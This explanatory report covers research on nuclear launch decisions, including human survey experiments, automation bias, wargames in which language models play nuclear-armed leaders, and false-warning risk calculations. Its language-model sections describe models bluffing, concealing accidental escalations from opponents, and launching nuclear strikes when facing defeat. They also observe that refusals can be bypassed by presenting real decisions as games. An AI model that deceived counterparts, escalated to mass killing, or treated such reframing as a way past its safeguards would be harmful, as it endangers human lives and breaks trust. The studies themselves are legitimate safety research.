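When the survey did not mention American deaths, about one respondent in seven chose the bomb. At 100 American deaths, more than one in five did. At 40,000, half of those offered a bomb that would kill 100,000 people chose it, as did 36 percent of those offered one that would kill 2 million. Below 8,000 American deaths, the share choosing the bomb depended little on which one respondents were offered, although one would kill twenty times as many people. Slovic and his colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

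Later in the survey, the researchers showed everybody both bombs and the ground war together and asked them to choose again.

| Bomb that respondents saw first | Chose a bomb at first | Chose either bomb when they saw both |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Kills 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Some of the rise in the second row would occur without any bias, because a person who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million should refuse the larger bomb and then accept the smaller one. Respondents were randomly assigned which bomb they saw first, so the first row indicates how many such people to expect. Since 31.6 percent accepted the smaller bomb when it was the only one available, consistent choices would have raised support in the other group from 27.6 to about 32 percent. Support rose to 40 percent, and the extra eight points apparently came from seeing the larger bomb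 first, which made the smaller one seem "kind of like a bargain", as one respondent put it.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* described the result as a decoy effect, in which a seller adds a poor option to make another look attractive. The published study rejects that label for the main shift, because the added option was the better one. The real test of a decoy was among respondents who saw the smaller bomb first, and adding the worse bomb hardly changed their total support.

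Another widely quoted figure also needs careful interpretation. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, by Post, Slovic and McDermott, reports that 37.4 percent of respondents changed their preference when the smaller bomb became available. More than half of them, 259 people, switched from the larger bomb to the smaller one, which would mean fewer deaths. The worrying group is the 169 people who switched from the ground war to a nuclear weapon.

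An American president also chooses from a short list of plans of different sizes. If the survey result applies to presidents, an adviser who began with the most destructive plan could, even without meaning to, make the president more willing to accept a smaller one. But respondents were choosing whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war they were winning, and they had no deadline, so the surveys don't show whether a countdown makes the effect stronger.

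### An explicit option not to launch

Presidents may always refuse to launch, but the sheets of paper in the Nuclear Biscuit did not list that option. Weiner ran a separate survey experiment to test whether this mattered. Some respondents saw only nuclear options with different death tolls, and others also saw an option not to launch. She told *Scientific American* that more people chose not to launch when that option was listed, and that these people would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest casualties.

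In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente summarise the finding more strongly. They write that many people choose not to launch when explicitly given that option, and that most choose some form of retaliation when they are not. They list the study, which Weiner wrote with Slovic, Kütt and two others, as a manuscript. Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

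Weiner infers that people who wanted to hold back lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody had shown them. That follows only if respondents with the shorter list could refuse. If the survey made them pick one of the nuclear options, more people would be expected to hold back once they could. Borger's session is better evidence on this point, though it is only one case. He could give any order he liked, but still described the pressure to take one of the Pentagon's options as almost overwhelming.

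Weiner recommends that advisers always present the option not to launch as prominently as the others. This seems sensible even if the effect is small. A president who wants to strike can ignore that option, and an enemy learns nothing from its inclusion, since everyone knows a president can decline to fire.

### Anger and the wish to punish

Post, Slovic and McDermott also asked people how they would feel after a serious military attack on their country. In their military sample, 89 percent expected to feel a high level of anger and 29 percent a high level of fear. Earlier research suggests that angry people underestimate risks and take more of them, while frightened people do the opposite. The researchers therefore worry that a president under attack would lean towards the riskier response.

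This evidence is at most suggestive, because the article gives no sample size and the respondents were predicting their feelings, which people often do badly. Officers may also find it easier to admit to anger than to fear. A stronger test would be to make some participants angry and measure whether they launch more often than the others.

The 2024 surveys provide firmer evidence on personality. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues counted how many of eight attitudes each respondent held, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents with five or more were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as those with one or none. Among Republicans, 43.5 percent supported the smaller strike, compared with 20.6 percent of Democrats, but among the most punitive respondents support was almost equal in the two parties, at 46.9 and 46.7 percent.

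These correlations do not prove that a wish to punish causes support for nuclear strikes. But if support varies this much from person to person, the public average is a poor guide to what a particular president, deciding alone, would do.

### Deferring to an AI's identification of an aircraft

Participants in these studies mostly took the facts as given and decided how to respond. Automation bias affects an earlier step, when someone must judge whether a machine's report is true.

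Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, they could receive a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and change their minds. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was. Changing an answer on good advice is sensible, so it suggests automation bias only if people do it more readily for a machine than for a human analyst.

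People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their responses.

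On this evidence, a short course on a new warning system could make officers worse at judging it if the course taught them what the system can do but not how it fails. Petrov would belong at the experienced end of the curve. But Horowitz and Kahn measured the experience people already had, rather than assigning people to gain it. People who like AI may both use it more and trust it more. If so, training a sceptic would not produce the same pattern.

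It is unclear from the Patriot shootdowns whether operators deferred to the software or simply followed their training. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes a laboratory experiment that separates the two. People monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and overall they monitored the instruments less well than those without it. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. They had been trained to do otherwise, so obedience to training cannot explain the mistake.

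Neither experiment involved nuclear weapons. Pogrebna and Paul came closer in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, with a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. Such a workshop can reveal problems that designers had not considered, but without a comparison group it cannot measure how often people defer to a faulty machine.

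### Whether the results apply to presidents

The participants in these experiments were students and paid survey respondents, not presidents and generals. Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that the findings still apply because leaders have the same kind of brain and expertise does not protect them from these biases, but that is partly an assumption. McDermott cites better evidence on one bias, a study by Jeffrey Friedman that found overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. This makes it unlikely that officials are immune to these biases, but the study did not test whether a list of options sways them as easily as it sways the participants in these experiments.

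Experience helps most when people learn quickly whether they were right. McDermott gives the example of weather forecasters, who are good at predicting rain because they make frequent forecasts and soon see the result. Warning officers get some such practice from the possible threats they regularly assess. A president gets none, so results from untrained volunteers probably apply more to presidents than to the officers who brief them.

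Presidents do not seem to make up for this with rehearsals. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for the decision. Other presidents occasionally joined tabletop discussions, but more often sent someone in their place. Some exercises may be secret, so others may have practised too. But if the finding is roughly right, a Washington policy professional who has been through the Nuclear Biscuit once has had more realistic practice than most presidents.

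The lack of real consequences could bias the results in either direction. Somebody about to kill millions of real people might hesitate far longer than a volunteer wearing a headset. Volunteers also have little reason to doubt the attack, because they came to experience one, whereas a real president would know that every such warning so far had been false. But a real president might also be more frightened than any volunteer, and no ethics committee would allow an experimenter to reproduce that fear.

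The percentages are especially unlikely to carry over. In Sagan and Valentino's original survey (2017), about 56 percent of respondents approved of killing 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 troops. In 2024, support was 50 percent when the bomb would save twice as many troops. The direction of an effect is more dependable. Support rose with American losses among both Democrats and Republicans. Even so, few researchers have repeated each other's work. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 256 articles published since the Cold War and found mostly scattered, one-off studies.

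Volunteers in the Nuclear Biscuit also decided alone, with advisers who followed a script. A real president's advisers could change their minds or argue with each other. That might help, as it did at the command posts in 1979, or make things worse, as it did on the *Vincennes*. To learn which is more likely in a nuclear crisis, experimenters would have to give the same warning to people deciding alone and to people with live advisers, some of them told to disagree.

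## Wargames played by language models

Researchers have also run simulated nuclear crises with large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Missile warning systems use different software, which classifies heat signals and radar echoes, so tests on language models don't measure how often that software will report a false attack.

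Armed forces have started to use language models for analysis and planning, so a model might one day draft the assessment or the list of options that a leader reads in a crisis. Wargames also allow a useful comparison between models and people. The models were trained on human writing, including much Cold War strategy, but they don't get tired and have no family to lose. If they too become more likely to choose nuclear weapons as a deadline approaches, human stress cannot be the only explanation.

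### A crisis game for three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while the other had 347 warheads and a very large army. Payne modelled them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

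On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action to take. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. Eight concessions ran from −5 for a symbolic gesture to −95 for complete surrender, and 0 meant pulling all forces back to where they had started. All-out conventional war scored 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. In general, the side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

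The program also caused accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the change was accidental.

### What changed when the games had deadlines

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games a model played against a copy of itself, but its averages include them.

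| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved much differently under a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, meaning an action of 450 or more, in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. Tests using only open-ended games would have made it look like the most cautious of the three models.

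GPT-5.2's opponents made roughly that mistake. In one game the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. For five turns GPT-5.2 had signaled conventional attacks and carried them out, and Claude forecast another. But GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. Its behavior on ordinary turns was a poor guide to what it would do on the last one, much as years of correct "no attack" reports are poor evidence that warning software is right when it reports a missile.

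The threshold figures are ambiguous because the scale puts two threats, at 850 and 950, above a nuclear strike at 450. A game can therefore count as crossing the tactical threshold even if the model only threatened the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2's median of 900 is halfway between the two threats.

GPT-5.2 also ended up in full-scale nuclear war twice without choosing it. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 made the choice itself, but he corrects this in his main text. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing included a warning that the enemy was about to strike.

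Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. On this view, the training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate but didn't rule it out, and the prospect of certain defeat was enough to make it escalate. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

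### Deadlines and scenarios that changed together

Twenty-one games is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's change. It crossed the threshold in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the six open-ended appearances came from a single game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

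The larger problem is that the deadline games also had different storylines. The open-ended scenarios were about the loyalty of allies and the rise of a new power. In one deadline scenario, the briefing stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, about the survival of the government, it stated that "all options must be considered". A model that acted on its briefing might have used nuclear weapons in those games even without a deadline.

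Payne concedes in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, but argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the story to be the main cause. He adds that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. That would be the right comparison, but he gives no figures for it, and his list of open-ended games does not include that scenario.

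The mineral scenario is Payne's best evidence, because its briefing did not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold in both games. Two games are too few to be conclusive, but Payne has published his code, so anyone could easily run a better test by playing each scenario many times with and without its deadline.

### A stated deadline and a shortage of time

In this tournament, a deadline was a statement in the prompt and a rule that ended the game. Nothing in the design hurried GPT-5.2, which went through the same three steps on the last turn as on the first. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 for each side on each turn. A current model can write 1,200 words in well under a minute, so even the president's seven minutes would not be a short deadline for it.

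The volunteers in the Nuclear Biscuit were short of time and knew what they would lose when the countdown ended. GPT-5.2 faced the prospect of loss but no shortage of time, so its failure cannot have been the kind of haste that psychologists describe in people. If people respond to an approaching loss in the same way, a few more minutes would not help them much, and ensuring that they would not lose the missiles by waiting would help more. Experiments on people would be needed to test whether they do respond this way.

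The deadlines also let a model strike on the last turn without suffering retaliation, because nothing happened afterward, whereas a president whose seven minutes ran out would still face the enemy's reply. Some of GPT-5.2's late strikes may therefore have been good moves within the game. This cannot be the full explanation, because half of the deadline games finished more than two turns early.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the effect of looming defeat separately from the effect of a deadline. He gave nine models the final round of a ten-round game in which the first nine rounds had already been played. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once with no possible retaliation. Depending on the version, the model's side was losing badly, level with its opponent, or far ahead. Each model played each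 version 30 times in English.

| Model | Launched when losing | Launched when level | Launched when far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every run had the same final round, so Opus must have launched because it was losing. This is cleaner evidence than Payne's that impending defeat can override a model's restraint, although it comes from a different model. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 had seemed cautious unless it was desperate, but here it launched even when it was far ahead.

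The closest equivalent to time pressure for a language model would be a limit on how much it can write before answering. Touchent set reasoning effort to low for every model that had the setting, and did not test a higher level for comparison. In a separate test, he told Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English, and its launch rate when far ahead rose from 40 to 93 percent. The instruction may have changed the style of the reasoning as well as its length, but the result is still a reason to doubt that more time to reason would make a model more careful.

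### Concessions and accidents

In about 650 decisions, no model in Payne's tournament chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made surrender harder for the models than escalation, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

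The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded while the other escalated lost territory, and territory decided the game. No option let a country give up something small in exchange for peace. Several briefings also warned that allies would defect or rivals would grow bolder if the leader backed down. The models could not see the actions' scores, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. A tournament that rewarded both sides for ending a crisis without a war would be a fairer test of whether models can back down.

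The models' response to accidents is harder to blame on the rules. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the prompts invited the affected side to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Some used the accident to appear more dangerous than they were, and their opponents treated the escalation as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. But the opponents had little evidence to distinguish an accident from a deliberate escalation, because the models often deliberately did more than they had signalled. The affected side's silence was the more serious failure. Norway had at least given notice of its 1995 rocket launch, although the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

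### The same question asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested eight models without having them play a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis or war and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts and put each one to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

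In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose whether to avoid escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

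That looks very different from Payne's tournament, where at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95 percent of games. Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than decisions. An average game had about sixteen turns, and so more than thirty decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest probably comes from the territorial contest and from Payne counting some threats as crossing the threshold.

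Jensen and colleagues found that the models often gave conflicting answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often a model gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis prompt, and how often it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
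| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A leader with seven minutes would probably ask a model only once and would not see this variation. The answer would come with a confident explanation, but another run might have given a different answer with equal confidence. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

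Models picked a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference may not reflect prejudice, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The researchers also tested the effect of telling models that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. The researchers did not test the effect of a deadline.

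The benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether a panel of generals would contradict itself less. Its answer options were also narrow. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine diplomacy with pressure.

### The first wargames, in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earlier studies. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs per model from each of three starting points, one of them entirely peaceful.

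All five models escalated at least somewhat, often in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched nuclear weapons, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did in about one action in 500 from the peaceful start. About 7 percent of the fifth model's actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This model, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

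The contrast between the two versions of GPT-4 is some evidence for Payne's idea that training on human ratings produces restraint. The evidence is imperfect because a model without that training is also worse at understanding what the game requires.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a wargame that had no nuclear options. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the second stage, an American automated weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts facing the same events.

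The results of this study were mixed, though later writers, including Payne, cite it as showing that models are more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. In the first stage, the models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the automated weapon select targets.

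The simulated discussions failed more clearly. The experts agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and the decisions hardly changed when the prompt described all the experts as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A president who asked one of these models to simulate a room of advisers would not have got the disagreement that makes real advisers useful.

Newer models have replaced all those tested in 2024 and the three in Payne's tournament. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 5.5. The studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues used some models newer than Payne's, but they set different problems, so neither repeats his tournament. Payne wrote in February that some follow-up work was under way.

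### Role-play, wording and the wish to win

A sceptic could say that these models are only acting. Their training data includes many stories and strategy books about nuclear crises, so a prompt that casts a model as a bold leader in a standoff may produce the kind of scene those books contain. Touchent found direct evidence that the way the decision is presented matters. When he asked plainly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, and all nine took part only after he presented the decision as a move in a board game.

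Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style whichever leader it represented, so the script cannot have determined everything. This shows that the models differ from one another, but not that any of them would act the same way outside a game. Rivera and colleagues tried to keep the models from treating the scenario as a game by telling them that their actions would have real consequences, and some still launched nuclear weapons. Even if models do act differently in games, armed forces that wanted a model's advice would have to get past its refusals, and might well do so by presenting real decisions as exercises.

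The results also depend heavily on wording. When Claude Sonnet was far ahead, it launched in 93 percent of runs if Touchent told it to reason in English and 37 percent if he told it to reason in Japanese, with the prompt in English both times. When Lamparth and colleagues added presidential priorities to their briefing, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. A model therefore has no fixed launch rate. This variation does not make the models safer advisers, because an officer writing a prompt in a crisis could not know which wording would change the answer. Human choices also shift with the list of options, but no survey in the previous section found a shift as large as the 56 percentage points between Claude's two launch rates.

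The most serious objection is that several of these games reward winning and penalize deaths little or not at all. In his prompt, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and he did not mention civilians. Launching was always the best move under the rules, so a model that launched was arguably doing what he had asked. In the benchmark, which had no winner, the models almost never used nuclear weapons. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the instruction to win probably explains much of the difference in nuclear use.

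The instruction does not fully explain the models' behavior, because Claude Opus had the same instruction as GPT-5.2 and, in the English runs, never launched unless it was losing. Claude Sonnet launched less often in English runs where its reasoning mentioned moral consequences, although the prompt did not mention them. Real leaders also want to win, and a model that takes deaths into account only when prompted would be a dangerous adviser to a president who had no time to prompt it.

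## Calculating the risk of a launch on false warning

The people and language models in these experiments mostly took the attack as a fact and chose a response. A president who receives a warning must also judge how likely it is that missiles are coming. That likelihood depends on how accurate the sensors are and how often real attacks and false alarms occur. Nobody knows the rate of real attacks, so every figure in the following example is illustrative.

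### The chance that an alarm is real

Suppose a country suffers one surprise missile attack every 1,000 years on average, and its satellites detect 99 percent of attacks. That gives 0.00099 true alarms a year. Suppose the satellites also raise two serious false alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is then

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 2) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percent.

The satellites detect 99 percent of attacks, but only about one alarm in 2,000 is real. When an alarm sounds, the president needs to know the second figure, which is the chance that an attack is under way.

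If a radar that works independently of the satellites confirms 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of false alarms, each year brings, on average, 0.00094 confirmed attacks and 0.02 confirmed false alarms. A confirmed alarm is therefore real about 4.5 percent of the time. Confirmation multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01), but those odds were very low before the radar confirmed it.

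In a crisis that makes an attack 100 times more likely, an alarm from the satellites alone is real about 4.7 percent of the time, and a confirmed alarm about 82 percent of the time. The sensors are no better than before the crisis, so the whole increase comes from someone's judgement that an attack is now 100 times more likely. If an attack is only ten times more likely, a confirmed alarm is real 32 percent of the time. The figure is also 32 percent if an attack is 100 times more likely but false alarms become ten times more common, perhaps because both sides are moving forces and holding exercises.

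NORAD apparently counted a crisis as evidence in much this way. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence report. When intelligence already pointed to an attack, an alarm from a single sensor could therefore be enough. In the example, giving the crisis and the radar equal weight is reasonable, since the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 and the radar by 95. But a satellite alarm combined with either one leaves the chance of an attack below 5 percent, far less than people would normally call high confidence. Blair adds that in a nuclear crisis NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so an ordinary breakdown could have counted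 as confirmation.

### When both sensors share a fault

The calculation so far assumes that whatever causes the satellites' false alarms does not affect the radar. If a share s of the false alarms instead comes from a fault that affects both, and the radar always confirms those, then the radar confirms s + (1 − s) × 0.01 of all false alarms.

| Share of false alarms from a shared fault | Confirmed alarm is real, ordinary times | Confirmed alarm is real, crisis |
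|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.43% | 30% |
| All | 0.05% | 4.5% |

In the bottom row, the radar adds nothing. The crisis figure is slightly lower than the 4.7 percent for satellites alone because the radar fails to confirm some real attacks.

A common-cause failure in just one false alarm in 100 halves the value of confirmation in ordinary times. Better radar would not help much. If one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault, a radar that wrongly confirms 0.1 percent of the others, instead of 1 percent, raises the probability that a confirmed warning is real in ordinary times only from 0.43 to 0.46 percent. Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share software, a communications line or a display, as the false attack data of 1979 showed. They can also both correctly detect a harmless rocket.

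### How sure a president would have to be

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from launching on a false alarm, and M the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, such as the silo missiles destroyed before they can be used. M excludes the deaths that the incoming warheads will cause whatever the president does.

Launching has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected loss of p × M. Launching is the better choice only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

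p > F ÷ (F + M).

If F is 100 times M, the president should launch only if an attack is more than 99 percent likely. Even the confirmed alarm in a crisis makes an attack only 82 percent likely. Reaching the threshold would require further independent evidence that is about 21 times more likely to appear in an attack than in a false alarm.

Survivable forces raise the threshold by lowering M. A country whose only missiles are in silos might lose its whole ability to retaliate if it waits, so its leaders might judge F to be only four times M. Their threshold would then be 80 percent, and the same alarm in the same crisis would exceed it. A country with submarines at sea loses much less by waiting. If F is 1,000 times M, its threshold is 99.9 percent.

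The formula takes the rate of attacks as given, but defenders of launch under attack would object that readiness to launch quickly helps prevent attacks. In the example, a president who launched on every confirmed alarm in ordinary times would start a war by mistake about once in 50 years. If a mistaken war and a real attack are about equally terrible, the policy would have to deter roughly one attack every 50 years to offset this risk, beyond those the submarines already deter. That seems like a lot when the assumed rate is one attack in 1,000 years.

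A government can keep the ability to launch quickly without intending to use it. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, calls this having a launch-on-warning option but not a launch-on-warning policy. The option might deter an enemy even if the president had privately decided not to launch unless at least 99 percent sure that an attack was real.

### When extra time helps

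Faster computers and communications can give a president more time to decide, but time alone does not change p. If software delivers the satellite report two minutes sooner, an alarm in a crisis is still real only 4.7 percent of the time. The president can think more calmly, which may prevent other kinds of mistakes, but has no better reason to believe the warning.

Saving time improves the estimate if new independent evidence arrives during that time. Marsh calculated in 1985 that radar would detect a submarine missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, while the president would have to decide by minute nine to launch missiles before impact at minute twelve. In the slowest case, the deadline would pass half a minute before the radar could detect the missile. Saving one minute elsewhere would give the president the radar result before the deadline. If the radar detected nothing, the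 estimated chance of an attack in the crisis example would fall from 4.7 to about 0.25 percent.

Studying the same satellite picture for another hour might add very little, since a reflection that looks like a rocket to one analyst may look like one to the next. But if the predicted impact time passes without a strike, that is almost conclusive evidence of a false warning. Marsh points out that if the display shows ten minutes to impact and the officers are still conferring after fifteen, there was probably no launch.

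Evidence is also useful only if it can change the decision. In ordinary times, a careful president with a 99 percent threshold for launching would wait whether or not the radar confirmed the alarm. The radar report would matter most to a president who was about to launch on far too little evidence.

### Published estimates

Marsh's thesis, written at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares two launch policies. She counted six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1980 and none in the next three years, and from this she estimated one false alarm a year. If presidents launched whenever one kind of sensor reported an attack, the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least a year. It could be much longer, because an alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president. Her count is rough, since she writes that the sensor sites had detected no launch in any of these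 cases, but Soviet submarines had fired missiles before the March 1980 conference.

Marsh then assumed that presidents would launch only if satellites and radar both reported an attack. A launch would take at least three of the 30 minutes before impact, so a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. With one false alarm a year at random times, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year. From this she calculated an expected wait of about 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

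These very long waits depend on her assumption that the false alarms are independent. If one alarm in 100 came from a fault that affected both kinds of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. In 1979, exercise data at NORAD imitated an entire attack, so such a fault was plausible when she wrote.

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) models a crisis in which both superpowers have adopted launch on warning because short flight times leave almost no time to identify a false alarm. Using NORAD's data, it estimates about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. This is not an annual risk of war, because the paper does not estimate how often such crises happen, and a leader might receive the alarm and still refuse to launch.

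In models of this type, the danger comes from alarms that are still unresolved when the time to decide runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that if the average alarm takes y minutes to resolve, the chance that one is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. If a 30-day crisis produces 21 such alarms and the average alarm takes one minute to resolve, leaders with 3.4 minutes to decide face a 50 percent chance that at least one alarm is still unresolved at the deadline. With seven minutes, the chance is about 2 percent.

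A few extra minutes can therefore greatly reduce the calculated risk, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data to check the shape of the curve. If a few alarms are much harder to explain than the rest, extra minutes will help less. The conference counts also exaggerate the danger because they include real missile tests and other routine work.

Barrett and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the risk. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster, and gave each uncertain input a range. They took one American-Russian crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate and assumed each crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They used NORAD's false alarm numbers from 1977 to 1983 and assumed Russia's were similar. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times.

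The median result was a 0.9 percent chance each year that either country would launch on a false warning. The mean was 2 percent because some combinations of inputs gave much higher risks. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 0.02 to 7 percent. The median fell to 0.3 percent under the assumption that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis. Without that assumption, it also fell to 0.3 percent if both countries kept their missile submarines far enough away to give the other side more time.

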